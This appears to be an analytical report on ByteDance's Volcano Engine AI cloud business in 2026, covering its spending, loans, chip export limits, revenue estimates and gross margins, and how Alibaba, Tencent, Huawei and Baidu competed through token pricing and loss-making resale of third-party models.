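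Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) gave a figure more than twice as high. Both could be accurate, since Feng's sources described a plan and Bloomberg's described the upper limit of a discussion. The figures may also differ in scope. Bloomberg reported that $70 billion would be more than double the 2025 total, which Aesop Academy (2026), a weaker source, puts at roughly $25 billion. The original plan of 160 billion yuan was about $23 billion, which would have been a cut from 2025 if both figures covered the same spending, so that plan probably left something out.

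*银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) reports that ByteDance was still considering the $70 billion in September and might spend $100 billion on AI in 2027 if business conditions stayed good. The 200 billion yuan figure for 2026 is firmer.

Capital spending also leaves out most rent, which is a large cost for ByteDance. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in October 2026 that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and leases most of it. A tenant typically installs its own servers, and the landlord provides the building, power and cooling. Leasing gets the servers running sooner and requires less cash up front, but the tenant owes rent even when the servers are lightly used.

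### How ByteDance pays

ByteDance can afford to spend far more than Volcano Engine earns. Bloomberg put ByteDance's 2025 profit at roughly $50 billion. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* put its net profit for the first half of 2026 at $20 billion. Half-year profit fell by a single-digit percentage even though revenue rose by around 30%.

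凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) gives ByteDance's net profit margin for the half-year as about 16.7%, compared with 21% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. That implies revenue of about $120 billion. At the margin it had a year earlier, ByteDance would have made $6 billion to $9 billion more profit. The fall was mainly due to AI spending, according to The Information, but part of that money went into the Doubao chatbot and other consumer products.

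The spending will also be slow to show up in profit. Companies normally spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. If 85 billion yuan of processors last five years, they reduce profit by 17 billion yuan a year, although ByteDance has to pay for them at the start.

A budget of $70 billion would exceed ByteDance's 2025 profit by $20 billion, which helps explain why the company went to the banks. It began talks in June about borrowing $20 billion, and by September it reportedly had commitments for $29.6 billion, though the banks were still settling their shares and nobody had signed. The loan would run for three years, with a possible extension to five, and fund general corporate purposes. Its initial interest rate would be 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars, compared with 0.85 points for ByteDance's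 previous offshore loan. On $29.6 billion, that difference would save about $50 million a year.

ByteDance also raised $6 billion by selling the game developer Moonton. Banks lent to ByteDance at some of the lowest rates in the Chinese technology industry, which suggests they don't think it is overreaching. But the rate is weak evidence of Volcano Engine's prospects, because ByteDance also owns Douyin and TikTok.

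### Chips at home

Chip supply constrains ByteDance as well as money, because both Washington and Beijing limit which chips it can buy. US rules bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most powerful chips. Washington approved exports of the less advanced H200, but Beijing had not allowed Chinese companies to import it when Feng wrote in May. Chinese authorities have also reportedly restricted the use of Nvidia chips in new data centres, so a company with permitted chips might still have trouble finding somewhere to install them.

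According to The Standard, ByteDance was likely to buy 20,000 H200s if both governments agreed. They would cost about $400 million, or 3% of the 85 billion yuan budget. The rest had to go on other chips, and ByteDance gave Chinese suppliers a larger share of its 2026 budget than before, partly to reduce political risk and partly because Beijing wanted it to.

The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026) reports that Nvidia suspended some shipments to China in November 2026, which made chip supply less certain. By early December, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Changing suppliers takes engineering work as well as money,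 because software that runs efficiently on one company's chips may run poorly on another's.

ByteDance is also developing its own chips, and Aesop Academy reports that ByteDance was working on a deal to buy millions of chips from the American company Qualcomm for its AI agents. Alibaba is further along with its own designs. Its chip business, T-Head, supplies the M890, which Alibaba Cloud began renting out in August 2026 in linked systems that can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters. T-Head plans to start selling a successor, the Zhenwu V900, in the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba's chief executive called it the most powerful AI chip in China, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

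A company that designs its own chips still depends on foreign suppliers if a foreign factory has to make them. The US Commerce Department's November rules also tightened scrutiny of the factories that make and package advanced chips, to stop Chinese designers from using plants in third countries. This could affect the chips ByteDance and Alibaba design, depending on where each company has them made.

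### Computing abroad

For several years Chinese companies could get around the chip restrictions by renting chips abroad. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres, according to an article published a year later on the Korean news site iNews24. The chips never entered China, because ByteDance's engineers could send their data and programs over the internet and get back a trained model.

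The United States moved to close this route on 15 November 2026. According to iNews24, a data centre abroad now needs a US licence to bring in advanced American chips if it supplies large amounts of computing to China-based companies or their subsidiaries. The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, which US export rules calculate from a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. The rule counts the chips in connected data centres together and also covers computing that a Chinese company obtains through an intermediary.

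Exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences under the new rules, although American companies are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. The rules take effect when the government publishes them in the *Federal Register*, but the text released in November included no date.

Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt under certain conditions, which could matter a great deal to ByteDance. It may be able to keep using American chips in Malaysia to choose videos for TikTok users, but the same data centre would need a licence to add chips for training the next version of Seedance.

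The restrictions could affect Volcano Engine's customers in China even if their own requests never leave the country. If ByteDance has to move more training to China, that work will compete with customers for the chips it has there. ByteDance was already short of computing power in 2026, when users of Seedance 2.0 had to queue for hours. An early sign of the likely effect comes from Tencent, whose president, Martin Lau, said its next model would take longer to train because of the restrictions, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026).

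### Volcano Engine's revenue and targets

Because ByteDance is private, its cloud revenue has to be pieced together from estimates, leaks and targets, which often measure different things:

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | More than 12 billion yuan | All of Volcano Engine |
| AI cloud revenue, 2025 | About 10 billion yuan | IDC's market total multiplied by Volcano Engine's share |
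| Model-service revenue, first half of 2026 | About 4.8 billion yuan | IDC's market total multiplied by Volcano Engine's share |
| Model-service target, 2026 | 15 billion yuan, reportedly raised from 10 billion | A goal for the calendar year |
| Seedance revenue | Reportedly about 1 billion yuan a month | The recent pace of one product |
| Annualised model revenue, 2026 | Reportedly $4 billion, or about 27 billion yuan | The recent pace scaled up to a year |
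| Long-term goal | 100 billion yuan | Annual revenue, originally for 2030 |

Volcano Engine's total revenue for 2025 was surely above IDC's figure of 10 billion yuan, which excludes ordinary cloud services, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact number. ByteDance's share of about 3% of the overall cloud market implies about 11.5 billion yuan. But that would mean no growth since 2024 and would leave little more than a billion yuan for everything outside AI. Either the 3% is too low or it leaves out part of the business.

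The $4 billion that The Next Web reported did not beat the 15-billion-yuan target, because it is an annualised figure. Such figures usually come from multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, while a yearly target counts what customers pay between January and December. A service whose monthly revenue grew steadily from 0.5 billion yuan in January to 2.25 billion in December would end the year with annualised revenue of 27 billion yuan, but would have earned only 16.5 billion.

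Annualised revenue is also a less dependable measure for token sales than for subscriptions, where software companies usually use it. A subscriber has typically agreed to pay for next month, but a film studio that spends 5 million yuan on Seedance while making a series may spend nothing once the series is finished.

The monthly figure for Seedance also needs care. A billion yuan a month would be 12 billion a year, but Volcano Engine made Seedance 2.0 generally available to companies only in April 2026. IDC's figures also imply that all providers together earned about 3.5 billion yuan from video generation in the first half of that year, or less than 0.6 billion a month. Either Seedance reached a billion a month after June, or the figure includes sales that IDC doesn't count, such as those to consumers or customers abroad.

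Even so, the 2026 target looks achievable. After earning about 4.8 billion yuan in the first half, Volcano Engine needed another 10.2 billion in the second, or 1.7 billion a month. The reported $4 billion is about 2.25 billion yuan a month, and at that pace the company would earn the remainder in four and a half months. This assumes that the $4 billion and IDC's figure cover the same sales, which is far from certain.

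The long-term goal is much more ambitious. Going from 12 billion yuan in 2024 to 100 billion in 2030 takes average growth of 42% a year. Volcano Engine has since brought the date forward, and the required growth would be 53% a year for 2029 or 70% for 2028. Model services have been growing far faster than that, but from a very small base and with help from an unusually successful video model.

### Eighty-five billion yuan of chips, ten billion of revenue

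ByteDance's original processor budget for 2026 was about 8.5 times Volcano Engine's AI cloud revenue for 2025. This ratio doesn't measure the return on investment, because the budget and the revenue are for different years and most of the chips are for uses other than the AI cloud business.

Paying companies probably accounted for less than an eighth of Doubao's token use in late 2025. If Volcano Engine's customers used an eighth of the new processors, their share would cost 10.6 billion yuan. Spread over five years, that is about 2.1 billion yuan a year, a fifth of the 2025 revenue.

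Customers may well use more than an eighth of the processors. Most AI cloud revenue in 2025 came from renting out machines, and a customer that rents a GPU occupies it without adding to Doubao's token count. Video also needs much more computing than ordinary text. If customers used half the processors, the annual cost would be 8.5 billion yuan, which would take up most of the 2025 revenue before ByteDance paid for electricity, buildings or staff.

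The answer therefore depends mainly on how ByteDance divides its computing between customers and its own apps, which it doesn't publish. The split matters more with the larger budget. If processors kept the same share of a $70 billion budget, ByteDance would spend about 250 billion yuan on them in 2026. Spread over five years, an eighth of that for customers would come to about 6 billion yuan a year, and half would come to 25 billion, which is well above the target for model services.

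A better test is how many chips ByteDance would still buy if it closed Volcano Engine. It would still need most of its chips for Doubao and Douyin, and it would go on training models for its own products. The cloud business costs only what ByteDance could save by closing it, so Volcano Engine could be worthwhile even if its revenue never came close to ByteDance's total spending on AI.

A wide gap between spending and revenue is normal among Chinese AI companies. In *China’s AI financing gap*, Stan (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that 13 listed companies will spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. Revenue from their AI labs covers less than 8% of that spending. ByteDance isn't listed, but its reported $4 billion of annualised model revenue would be about 6% of a $70 billion budget, or 13% of a 200 billion yuan budget. Rhodium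 also put the annualised revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion. ByteDance would have more than a third of that if the two figures were comparable, so it is earning relatively well in a market that is still small.

### Is there a gross margin?

Tan Dai says Volcano Engine seeks "scale with gross margin", which is a narrower claim than saying it is profitable. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of supplying a service, which for a model are mainly chips and electricity. It normally leaves out the cost of developing the model and paying salespeople, so a business can have a healthy gross margin and still lose money.

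If Volcano Engine handled half of the tokens in IDC's count, it earned roughly 3.4 yuan per million tokens across text, images and video in the first half of 2026. 黄青春 estimated the computing cost at 0.7 to 1.3 yuan per million, which would leave a gross margin of 61% to 79%. But that cost is an average for all Doubao use, including vast amounts of cheap consumer chat, while Volcano Engine gets most of its model revenue from video, which is much more expensive to produce.

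Testing video and text separately is safer. Across the market, video brought in roughly 30 to 40 yuan per million tokens. 程书书 thought the price of Seedance 2.0 Mini, 23 yuan per million, was already close to the cost of computing. If Volcano Engine received the market average and its computing cost was 23 yuan, it would keep between a quarter and two-fifths of its video revenue as gross profit. Applying that margin to all 4.3 billion yuan it earned from video and other non-text models gives a gross profit of 1.0 billion to 1.85 billion yuan.

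Language models probably reduce the total gross profit. Volcano Engine earned about 0.5 billion yuan in revenue from them, but supplying them would cost 0.95 billion to 1.75 billion yuan at 黄青春's rates, on the same assumption about its share of tokens. That would be a loss of 0.45 billion to 1.25 billion yuan. Model services as a whole would have made anywhere from a loss of 0.2 billion yuan to a gross profit of 1.4 billion, on revenue of 4.8 billion.

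Tan's claim is therefore plausible, and most of that range supports it. Text probably costs less than assumed here, because 黄青春's average includes some video, but the standard version of Seedance presumably costs more to run than Mini. Discounts could also remove much of the margin. A 30% discount on video priced at 35 yuan per million tokens would leave Volcano Engine with 24.5 yuan, barely more than the assumed cost. The June 2026 price increases should help with text, but they came too late to affect these figures much. These estimates exclude machine rental, for which there isn't enough information to estimate a margin.

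### Alibaba's published results

Alibaba publishes the figures that ByteDance keeps private. The table combines June-quarter figures from Alibaba's results announcement, *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (阿里巴巴, 2026), with the September results reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Adjusted EBITA is profit before interest, tax and certain other costs but after depreciation, so it reflects the wear on chips and buildings. The June cloud profit is revenue multiplied by the published margin.

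| Billion yuan | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Cloud adjusted EBITA | About 5.8 (12% of revenue) | 8.8 (14.5%) |
| AI labs and apps, adjusted EBITA | –13.9 | –10.5 |
| Group capital spending | 67.8 | 50.5 |
| Group free cash flow | –44.7 | –34.5 |

Alibaba's cloud is profitable and growing quickly. In the September quarter, its revenue rose 53% from a year earlier, and its revenue from outside customers rose 64%. AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, nearly as much as the 21.3 billion from the whole first half of the year. The quarterly figure is higher than Volcano Engine's model-service target for all of 2026, although it also includes other AI products such as rented machines.

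Alibaba Cloud's profit looks less impressive once the cost of developing models is included. Alibaba reports its AI labs and the Qwen apps separately from the cloud, and their combined loss exceeded the cloud's profit by about 8.1 billion yuan in the June quarter and 1.7 billion in the September quarter. The cloud's revenue also includes computing that it supplies to Alibaba's own labs. Volcano Engine could easily have a good margin likewise, while ByteDance's Seed team, which makes its models, spends far more than the cloud business brings in.

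Alibaba's capital spending was 118 billion yuan over the two quarters, slightly more than its cloud revenue of 109 billion. At that pace it would spend about 236 billion yuan a year, somewhat more than ByteDance's May plan but only half of $70 billion. Alibaba attributed the increase to faster expansion, more expensive chip components and additional ordinary processors for agents, which need them to run software between calls to a model.

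Paying for all this is harder for Alibaba than for ByteDance. In the September quarter, Alibaba's operations generated 15.7 billion yuan in cash (陈杨园, 2026, *阿里最新财报*), less than a third of its capital spending. Alibaba raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares in August and had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, so it is in no danger of running out soon. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects the heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and positive cash flow in the second half of 2028. He also expects AI computing to pay back its cost within three years.

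The November export rules have made those plans less certain. Wu told investors that Alibaba might reduce its long-term targets for computing capacity and total investment, and forecast cloud revenue growth of 30% to 45% in the following year. Alibaba still aims for more than $100 billion in annual revenue from outside cloud customers by 2030, with a 20% margin. That revenue target is nearly seven times Volcano Engine's 100-billion-yuan goal. Growth of 30% on just the last two quarters' revenue would add 33 billion yuan, more than twice what Volcano Engine hopes to earn from models in all of 2026.

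## How have Alibaba and the other cloud providers responded?

Alibaba has reorganised its AI business around tokens and agents, and wants to sell companies every layer of AI cloud, including chips it designs itself. Tencent and Huawei held back from the AI cloud market in 2025 for reasons mostly unrelated to ByteDance, and Baidu has kept to large projects for particular industries. Competition has been fiercest among salespeople, who by mid-2026 were reselling other companies' models, probably at a loss.

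### Alibaba's full range

On the August 2026 earnings call, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described the AI cloud platform as the biggest "super app" of the AI era, according to 谢泽锋 (2026), in *AI时代的云计算，少数派繁荣*. Wu expects companies to do heavy AI work such as training and adapting models, running them on a large scale and operating agents. Wu argued that, in the long run, most of this work will need a "full-stack" platform, on which one provider supplies the chips, machines, software and models.

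The argument is strongest for a customer such as a carmaker, which may store years of road video, train a driving model on it, run a voice assistant in its cars and use agents to answer drivers' complaints. Moving that much video between clouds is slow and expensive, so the carmaker has good reason to train its model where it already stores the video. A provider that designs its own chips can also adapt its models to them and avoid paying another chip designer's profit margin. The furniture retailer has much less to gain, because it can leave its website on Alibaba's servers and send its customers' questions to Doubao.

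Alibaba has started using its own chips for some of this work. 新浪财经's *吴泳铭：平头哥三代GPU加速推进，正成为阿里全栈AI的支撑底座* (2026) reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on T-Head's chips. Bailian, the service through which Alibaba sells models by the token, already uses Chinese chips to answer requests. After the V900, Wu plans to mass-produce another chip, the J900, in 2028. In his reported remarks, Wu did not say what share of Alibaba's computing these chips supply, and most of it may still come from elsewhere.

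Wu also defended the cost of developing models. On 19 November he told analysts that an app without a distinctive and stronger model may struggle to keep users, and that apps built on the same model are very easy to replace, according to 每日经济新闻's *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高* (2026). ByteDance seems to agree, since it keeps some of its best models for its own cloud.

Little of this began as a response to Volcano Engine. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程子姣, 2026) reports that Alibaba's revenue from AI products at least doubled from a year earlier in each of the 13 quarters to September 2026. That run started in the third quarter of 2023, more than half a year before ByteDance sold its first Doubao model to a company. American export controls would be reason enough for Alibaba to design chips even if it had no Chinese competitors. ByteDance has probably had more influence on Alibaba's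 sales pitch, because Alibaba can offer a full range and Volcano Engine, with its small business in ordinary cloud services, largely can't.

Executives present such spending favourably on earnings calls, but some of Wu's statements can be checked. In August he said that annualised revenue from AI products had passed 49.5 billion yuan, or $7.3 billion, and made up 35% of the cloud's revenue from outside customers (钛媒体's *吴泳铭：阿里AI年化收入突破495亿元*). He expected it to approach $10 billion in the next quarter, according to 格隆汇's *阿里吴泳铭：预计下季度AI相关产品ARR将接近100亿美元* (2026). Alibaba then reported 17.9 billion yuan for the September quarter, or about 72 billion yuan annualised. That is $10.6 billion at the same exchange rate, slightly above his forecast.

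In August Wu called the return on Alibaba's spending on AI computing highly certain, according to 蓝鲸财经's *阿里吴咏铭：平头哥芯片训练推理多样性国产第一* (2026). But by November he was warning investors that Alibaba might reduce its long-term targets for computing capacity because of the new American export rules.

### Alibaba's turn to tokens and agents

Alibaba's changes to model sales and office agents look more like a response to ByteDance. In September 2025, Alibaba dismissed public token counts as the tip of an iceberg. By 17 March 2026, it had set up a business group, Alibaba Token Hub, that reports directly to Wu, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba Cloud raises AI service prices by up to 34%* (2026).

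谢泽锋 reports that at a meeting about the 2026 financial year, Wu said annualised AI revenue was more than 8 billion yuan and that he expected it to exceed 30 billion by the end of the year. The 8 billion can't include all of Alibaba's AI products, which brought in about 8.9 billion yuan in the March quarter alone, so it probably covers models and the applications built on them. If so, Alibaba was aiming to finish 2026 slightly above the 27 billion yuan of annualised model revenue that ByteDance had reportedly reached.

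The starting figure of eight billion yuan a year is plausible. It equals about 0.67 billion a month, while estimates from IDC's data put Alibaba's model-service revenue at an average of 0.45 billion a month over the first half of 2026. Alibaba's daily token revenue grew about 15-fold in five months, according to the headline of a May article in 每日经济新闻, and a business growing that fast would pass its six-month average well before June.

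On August 3, Alibaba opened a public trial of QwenWork, an office agent product that combined three earlier ones, QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong. 黄燕华 (2026), in *从价格战转向价值战，云计算的竞争逻辑变了*, describes it as the first product in the industry to offer an agent on the user's computer, an agent in the cloud and agents that colleagues share. Alibaba later released a second version designed for whole teams.

The trial began four days after ByteDance announced that it would merge Feishu's sales staff into Volcano Engine. Alibaba must have started work earlier, because combining three products takes longer than four days. QwenWork also came out three weeks before ByteDance's Doubao Work. Both companies had probably seen the same benefit in connecting agents to workplace software.

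### Tencent keeps its chips, then returns with an agent

In 2025, Tencent gave its own products priority for its GPUs and put less into selling AI computing to other companies. Huawei also pulled back, and IDC recorded slight falls in both companies' shares of the AI cloud market in the first half of the year, according to Gülen. A company that keeps its chips for itself will lose share whoever its competitors are, though Edison Lee may be right that ByteDance was taking share from Tencent and Huawei.

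Keeping its GPUs for its own products made commercial sense for Tencent. It couldn't buy as many advanced chips as it wanted, and any GPU it rented to a customer was unavailable for WeChat, which has 1.4 billion users. Its cloud business had also recently recovered from years of losses and cutbacks. Pony Ma, the chief executive, confirmed that the business made a profit at scale in 2025, and competing with Volcano Engine on price would have put that profit at risk. 谢泽锋 says the business concentrates on particular uses and doesn't try to be the largest provider.

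Tencent returned to the market with agents rather than rented machines. In March 2026 The Information reported that Shuyu Zhang, a newly hired product manager, had the idea for QClaw, an agent built on OpenClaw that users could install with one click and control through WeChat. Tencent was also secretly developing an agent for WeChat itself, hoping to overtake Alibaba and ByteDance. This is clearer evidence of a response to ByteDance than the decision about GPUs, although the WeChat project is mainly for consumers.

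Tencent's main product for companies is WorkBuddy, an agent for office tasks. It had 20.97 million visits in June 2026, the most of any Chinese office agent, according to 谢泽锋. The number of users is much smaller, since one employee can make dozens of visits a month, and fewer still pay. But the gross margin on paying users is comparable to that of Tencent Cloud as a whole, which is unusual when many companies are selling AI at a loss to attract customers.

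By August, Tencent had moved QClaw's business and part of its team into the cloud department that runs WorkBuddy. 黄燕华 sees this as a way to connect the agents more closely with Tencent Docs and WeCom, Tencent's workplace messaging app. Alibaba and ByteDance made much the same change within a few weeks of Tencent.

Tencent has also started to spend heavily on computing. In the June quarter its capital spending was 52.8 billion yuan, and it prepaid another 51.4 billion for computing power. 谢泽锋 thinks its capital spending could reach 200 billion yuan for the year, close to the firmer estimate of ByteDance's budget. Tencent's weakness is its Hunyuan family of models, which investors doubt can match the best. It has told its developers that Hunyuan 5 must be among the leading models. If they succeed, Tencent will have a better model to sell through its cloud, but its own products will also need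 more of the new chips.

### Huawei sells the chips

Huawei has scaled back its AI cloud plans and now concentrates on selling its Ascend AI chips directly, according to Gülen. Both businesses need the same scarce chips. Huawei can rent out a chip in its own data centre for several years, but it has to supply the building and electricity and find enough customers to keep the chip busy. Selling the chip brings in the money at once and passes those costs and risks to the buyer.

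Direct sales also suit many of Huawei's likely customers. A state-owned bank that wants to keep its data in-house can put Ascend servers in its own building and run an open-weight model on them. Huawei earns money from the sale, but the sale doesn't count toward its share of the AI cloud market, so market rankings understate its role in Chinese AI.

The strategy could let Huawei profit from its competitors' growth. In April 2026 The Information reported that DeepSeek's V4 model would be able to run on Huawei's latest chips, and called this a victory for Huawei. Cloud providers that want to offer V4 now have a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. American export controls and Beijing's preference for Chinese chips explain Huawei's strategy much better than anything ByteDance has done. ByteDance is moving part of its chip budget to Chinese suppliers, so it may end up helping Huawei more as a customer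 than it hurts Huawei as a competitor.

### Baidu and industry projects

Baidu sells AI mainly as large projects tailored to individual organisations, concentrating on government, transport, energy and manufacturing. Its Qianfan platform provides tools for each stage of a project, from labelling data to training and running a model. According to 谢泽锋, Baidu won large-model contracts with a disclosed value of 1.386 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, several times as much as any other cloud provider.

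This total favours Baidu because it includes only contracts with a disclosed value. Government bodies and state-owned companies generally publish their tender results, while a private company that buys Doubao tokens has no reason to disclose what it spends. A contract can also bring in revenue over several years. The total is good evidence that Baidu leads in public tenders for large-model projects, but weak evidence of its position in the rest of the market.

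Like Alibaba, Baidu presents itself as a supplier of every layer, with its own Kunlun chips, cloud, Ernie models and agents. Shen Dou, who runs the cloud business, argues that designing the layers to work together avoids the losses that occur when chips, software and models come from different companies. Alibaba also has its own products in all four layers, but 谢泽锋 considers Baidu almost the only Chinese company that does, on the weak ground that Alibaba offers other developers' open models alongside its own.

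Baidu was selling systems of this kind before Volcano Engine became a serious competitor. The work suits Baidu because buyers care about industry knowledge and experience with similar organisations, both of which Lee found lacking at ByteDance. The two companies still compete, however. Volcano Engine won more contracts for agent platforms than any other company in late 2024 and early 2025, and each platform could grow into a larger project.

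### Why computing became more expensive

After cutting prices for nearly twenty years, Chinese cloud providers began raising them in March 2026. Tencent went first. On 11 March it ended free trials of several models and raised the prices of two of its own by more than 400%, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026). iTiger's *Unprecedented Price Surge Hits China's Cloud Market* reports that the input price of one of them, HY2.0 Instruct, rose from 0.8 yuan per million tokens to about 4.5 yuan. The old price was the same as Doubao Pro's in 2024. For the furniture retailer's million requests, the input would have gone from 1,600 yuan to about 9,000.

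Alibaba and Baidu followed on 18 March by announcing price increases. From 18 April Alibaba charged 5% to 34% more for AI computing, so a customer that had rented GPUs for 30,000 yuan a month could have to pay as much as 40,200. It also charged 30% more for a type of fast file storage that AI systems use. Heise's *Alibaba Cloud increases prices by up to 34 percent* reports that some database products became more expensive too. Baidu raised its AI computing prices by about 5% to 30%.

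One cause was the cost of memory chips, which every AI server needs in large quantities. According to Sinolink Securities figures cited by Caixin, the price of one common type increased 19-fold in 2025, and the price of a newer type increased sixfold. Memory is only one part of a server, so the total cost of a server rose much less. Alibaba also raised the rent on T-Head's Zhenwu 810E, which suggests that designing its own processors gave it little protection from shortages elsewhere in the supply chain.

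Demand was growing at the same time. Cheng Yu (2026), in *Cloud providers seen pushing up AI service rates*, reports that daily token use by OpenClaw on OpenRouter, an international service that gives developers access to many models, rose from 80.6 billion on 3 February to 358 billion in early March. Bailian had its fastest growth ever between January and March, and Alibaba moved scarce chips to it from other work. Higher rents helped free up chips, because a customer renting a GPU for an unimportant project might give it up when the price rose, and Alibaba could then use it to sell tokens.

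ByteDance did not cause most of these pressures. Amazon had already raised the price of the machines customers use for training by 15% in January, and Google had announced increases before the Chinese companies did. If anything, Alibaba's increase gave Volcano Engine an opportunity, since Volcano Engine said at the time that it would not follow its competitors' increases.

### Why models became cheaper to buy

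While rents rose, discounts on tokens from the most popular models kept growing. GPUs are scarce at every provider, so a customer who leaves Alibaba over a 34% increase may find that Baidu has raised its price too. But any cloud with the chips can offer an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, and customers can switch easily because the answers are much the same everywhere. Wu's warning about apps that share a model also applies to clouds that share one.

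The most popular models in early 2026 often came from independent developers. According to Leiphone, cloud providers told their salespeople at the start of the year to sell only in-house models. But customers wanted whichever model was best for the job, which for programming was often Zhipu's GLM. One salesperson estimated that Zhipu had more than half of the demand for Chinese coding models.

Such leads could vanish quickly. Zhipu's share price had risen by more than 1,100% by mid-July, then fell 40% in two days when its rival Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to Fortune (2026). A cloud provider that sold only its own models would have missed the demand for both companies' models. The providers therefore began letting salespeople count the full revenue from other companies' models towards their targets.

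Soon every large cloud provider was selling GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, and price was almost the only difference between their offers. If one provider offered GLM at 60% of the list price, another would offer 58%. Customers showed screenshots of one provider's quote to the next and asked for a better price.

DeepSeek put more pressure on prices with V4. The phone and car maker Xiaomi was among the developers that responded with cuts (Chang, *DeepSeek V4 forces rivals to slash prices, rattling China's cloud providers*). The smaller version, V4 Flash, cost about 28 cents for the same amount of output that cost $25 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero*, 2026). OpenAI's programming tool Codex also became cheaper to use, because subscribers could earn fresh allowances through some referral offers. Some Chinese companies opened foreign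 bank cards for their staff so that employees could subscribe as individuals, and bought fewer tokens from Chinese clouds.

Some of the discounts only reversed earlier price increases. Zhipu had raised its prices by up to 100% in February. If a token price doubled from 1 yuan to 2, a discount to 60% of the new list price would bring it down to 1.20 yuan, still more than before, and a discount to 48% would bring it to 0.96 yuan. The increases and discounts were therefore less contradictory than they look, at least for Zhipu's customers.

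### A sale at a loss

Several clouds resold models from Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek at 48% of the list price, and reportedly at as little as 30%. Suppose the furniture retailer wants GLM tokens with a list price of 500,000 yuan. Zhipu was offering 20% off, so a cloud buying on those terms would pay 400,000 yuan. A large reseller might get a bigger discount, and the last column of the table shows the case where it pays half the list price.

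| Resale price | Retailer pays | Cloud's result if it pays 80% of list | Cloud's result if it pays 50% of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of list | 300,000 yuan | –100,000 yuan | +50,000 yuan |
| 48% of list | 240,000 yuan | –160,000 yuan | –10,000 yuan |
| 30% of list | 150,000 yuan | –250,000 yuan | –100,000 yuan |

At 48%, the cloud loses money even on the better terms. It might avoid paying Zhipu by running an open-weight version of the model on its own machines, if the licence allows that. It would then give up the income from renting that GPU time to someone else at 2026 prices, a loss that is harder to see because the cloud gets no bill for it.

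Vouchers for ordinary cloud services also hide part of the loss, since their cost doesn't count against model revenue. Leiphone reports that a salesperson could add 20,000 or 30,000 yuan of credit to a purchase of this size, which the retailer might spend on storage it was going to buy anyway.

Salespeople could also get vouchers more easily than discounts, because small vouchers needed little approval. The staff who approve discounts have gross margin targets and no stake in whether a deal closes, so a salesperson could spend months on a customer and then have the discount refused. Some large customers received several hundred thousand yuan in credit, and at the end of a quarter one unnamed provider subsidised sales in eastern, southern and northern China in turn.

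Sales targets help explain why anyone would want such business. One company raised its 2026 target for model services to more than 10 million yuan per salesperson, though some had sold only a few hundred thousand yuan's worth the year before. A salesperson who reached 10 million yuan entirely by reselling GLM at 48% of list price would sell tokens listed at 20.8 million yuan. If the cloud provider paid 80% of list price for those tokens, it would lose 6.7 million yuan, but the salesperson would still meet the target.

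Cheap models make such a target even harder to reach. If V4 Flash's 28-cent price covers a million output tokens, then 10 million yuan buys more than 5 trillion even at full price, about a third of what all of China's public model services handled on an average day in early 2026.

Cloud providers have sold at a loss before to win customers. Tencent once won a cloud contract with Xiamen's city government by bidding 0.01 yuan. Leiphone compared the resale of competitors' models to the destructive price competition of 2021 in an August headline. But providers may have less time to recover their losses on discounted GLM tokens, because a company that buys them can leave the next day, while a government that has moved its databases to a new cloud will probably stay for years.

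Leiphone names the developers whose models the clouds resold, but not the clouds that gave particular discounts. Its headline refers to BAT, short for Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and its sources are salespeople under pseudonyms. The low prices may also have applied to only some customers. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Alibaba, or any other single provider, sold most of its models this way. Wu said in August that AI products had a much higher gross margin than the average for Alibaba's cloud products, which would be difficult to achieve if heavily discounted resale made up much of its AI sales.

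### Pressure inside the sales teams

The salesperson whom Leiphone calls Zhang Yada knew that 2026 would be hard after a February strategy meeting that nobody was allowed to miss or join late. The company told staff there to focus on models and computing power. It raised its targets again when OpenClaw became popular in March. In the second quarter, it gave sales staff a few weeks to increase daily token revenue to several times its previous level.

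Managers promised no more sprints for a while, but another began in August. By the 12th, Zhang was getting frequent calls about how to make up the shortfall by the end of the month. In a different team, more than a dozen salespeople from one region resigned together. The company classified this as a management accident, and senior executives reportedly told the team's leader that they would lose their job too if one more person left.

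Tencent Cloud set fairly modest targets for token revenue and didn't require staff to sell Hunyuan or WorkBuddy, which fits its limited interest in market share. Even so, some salespeople who moved there from Alibaba left after three months.

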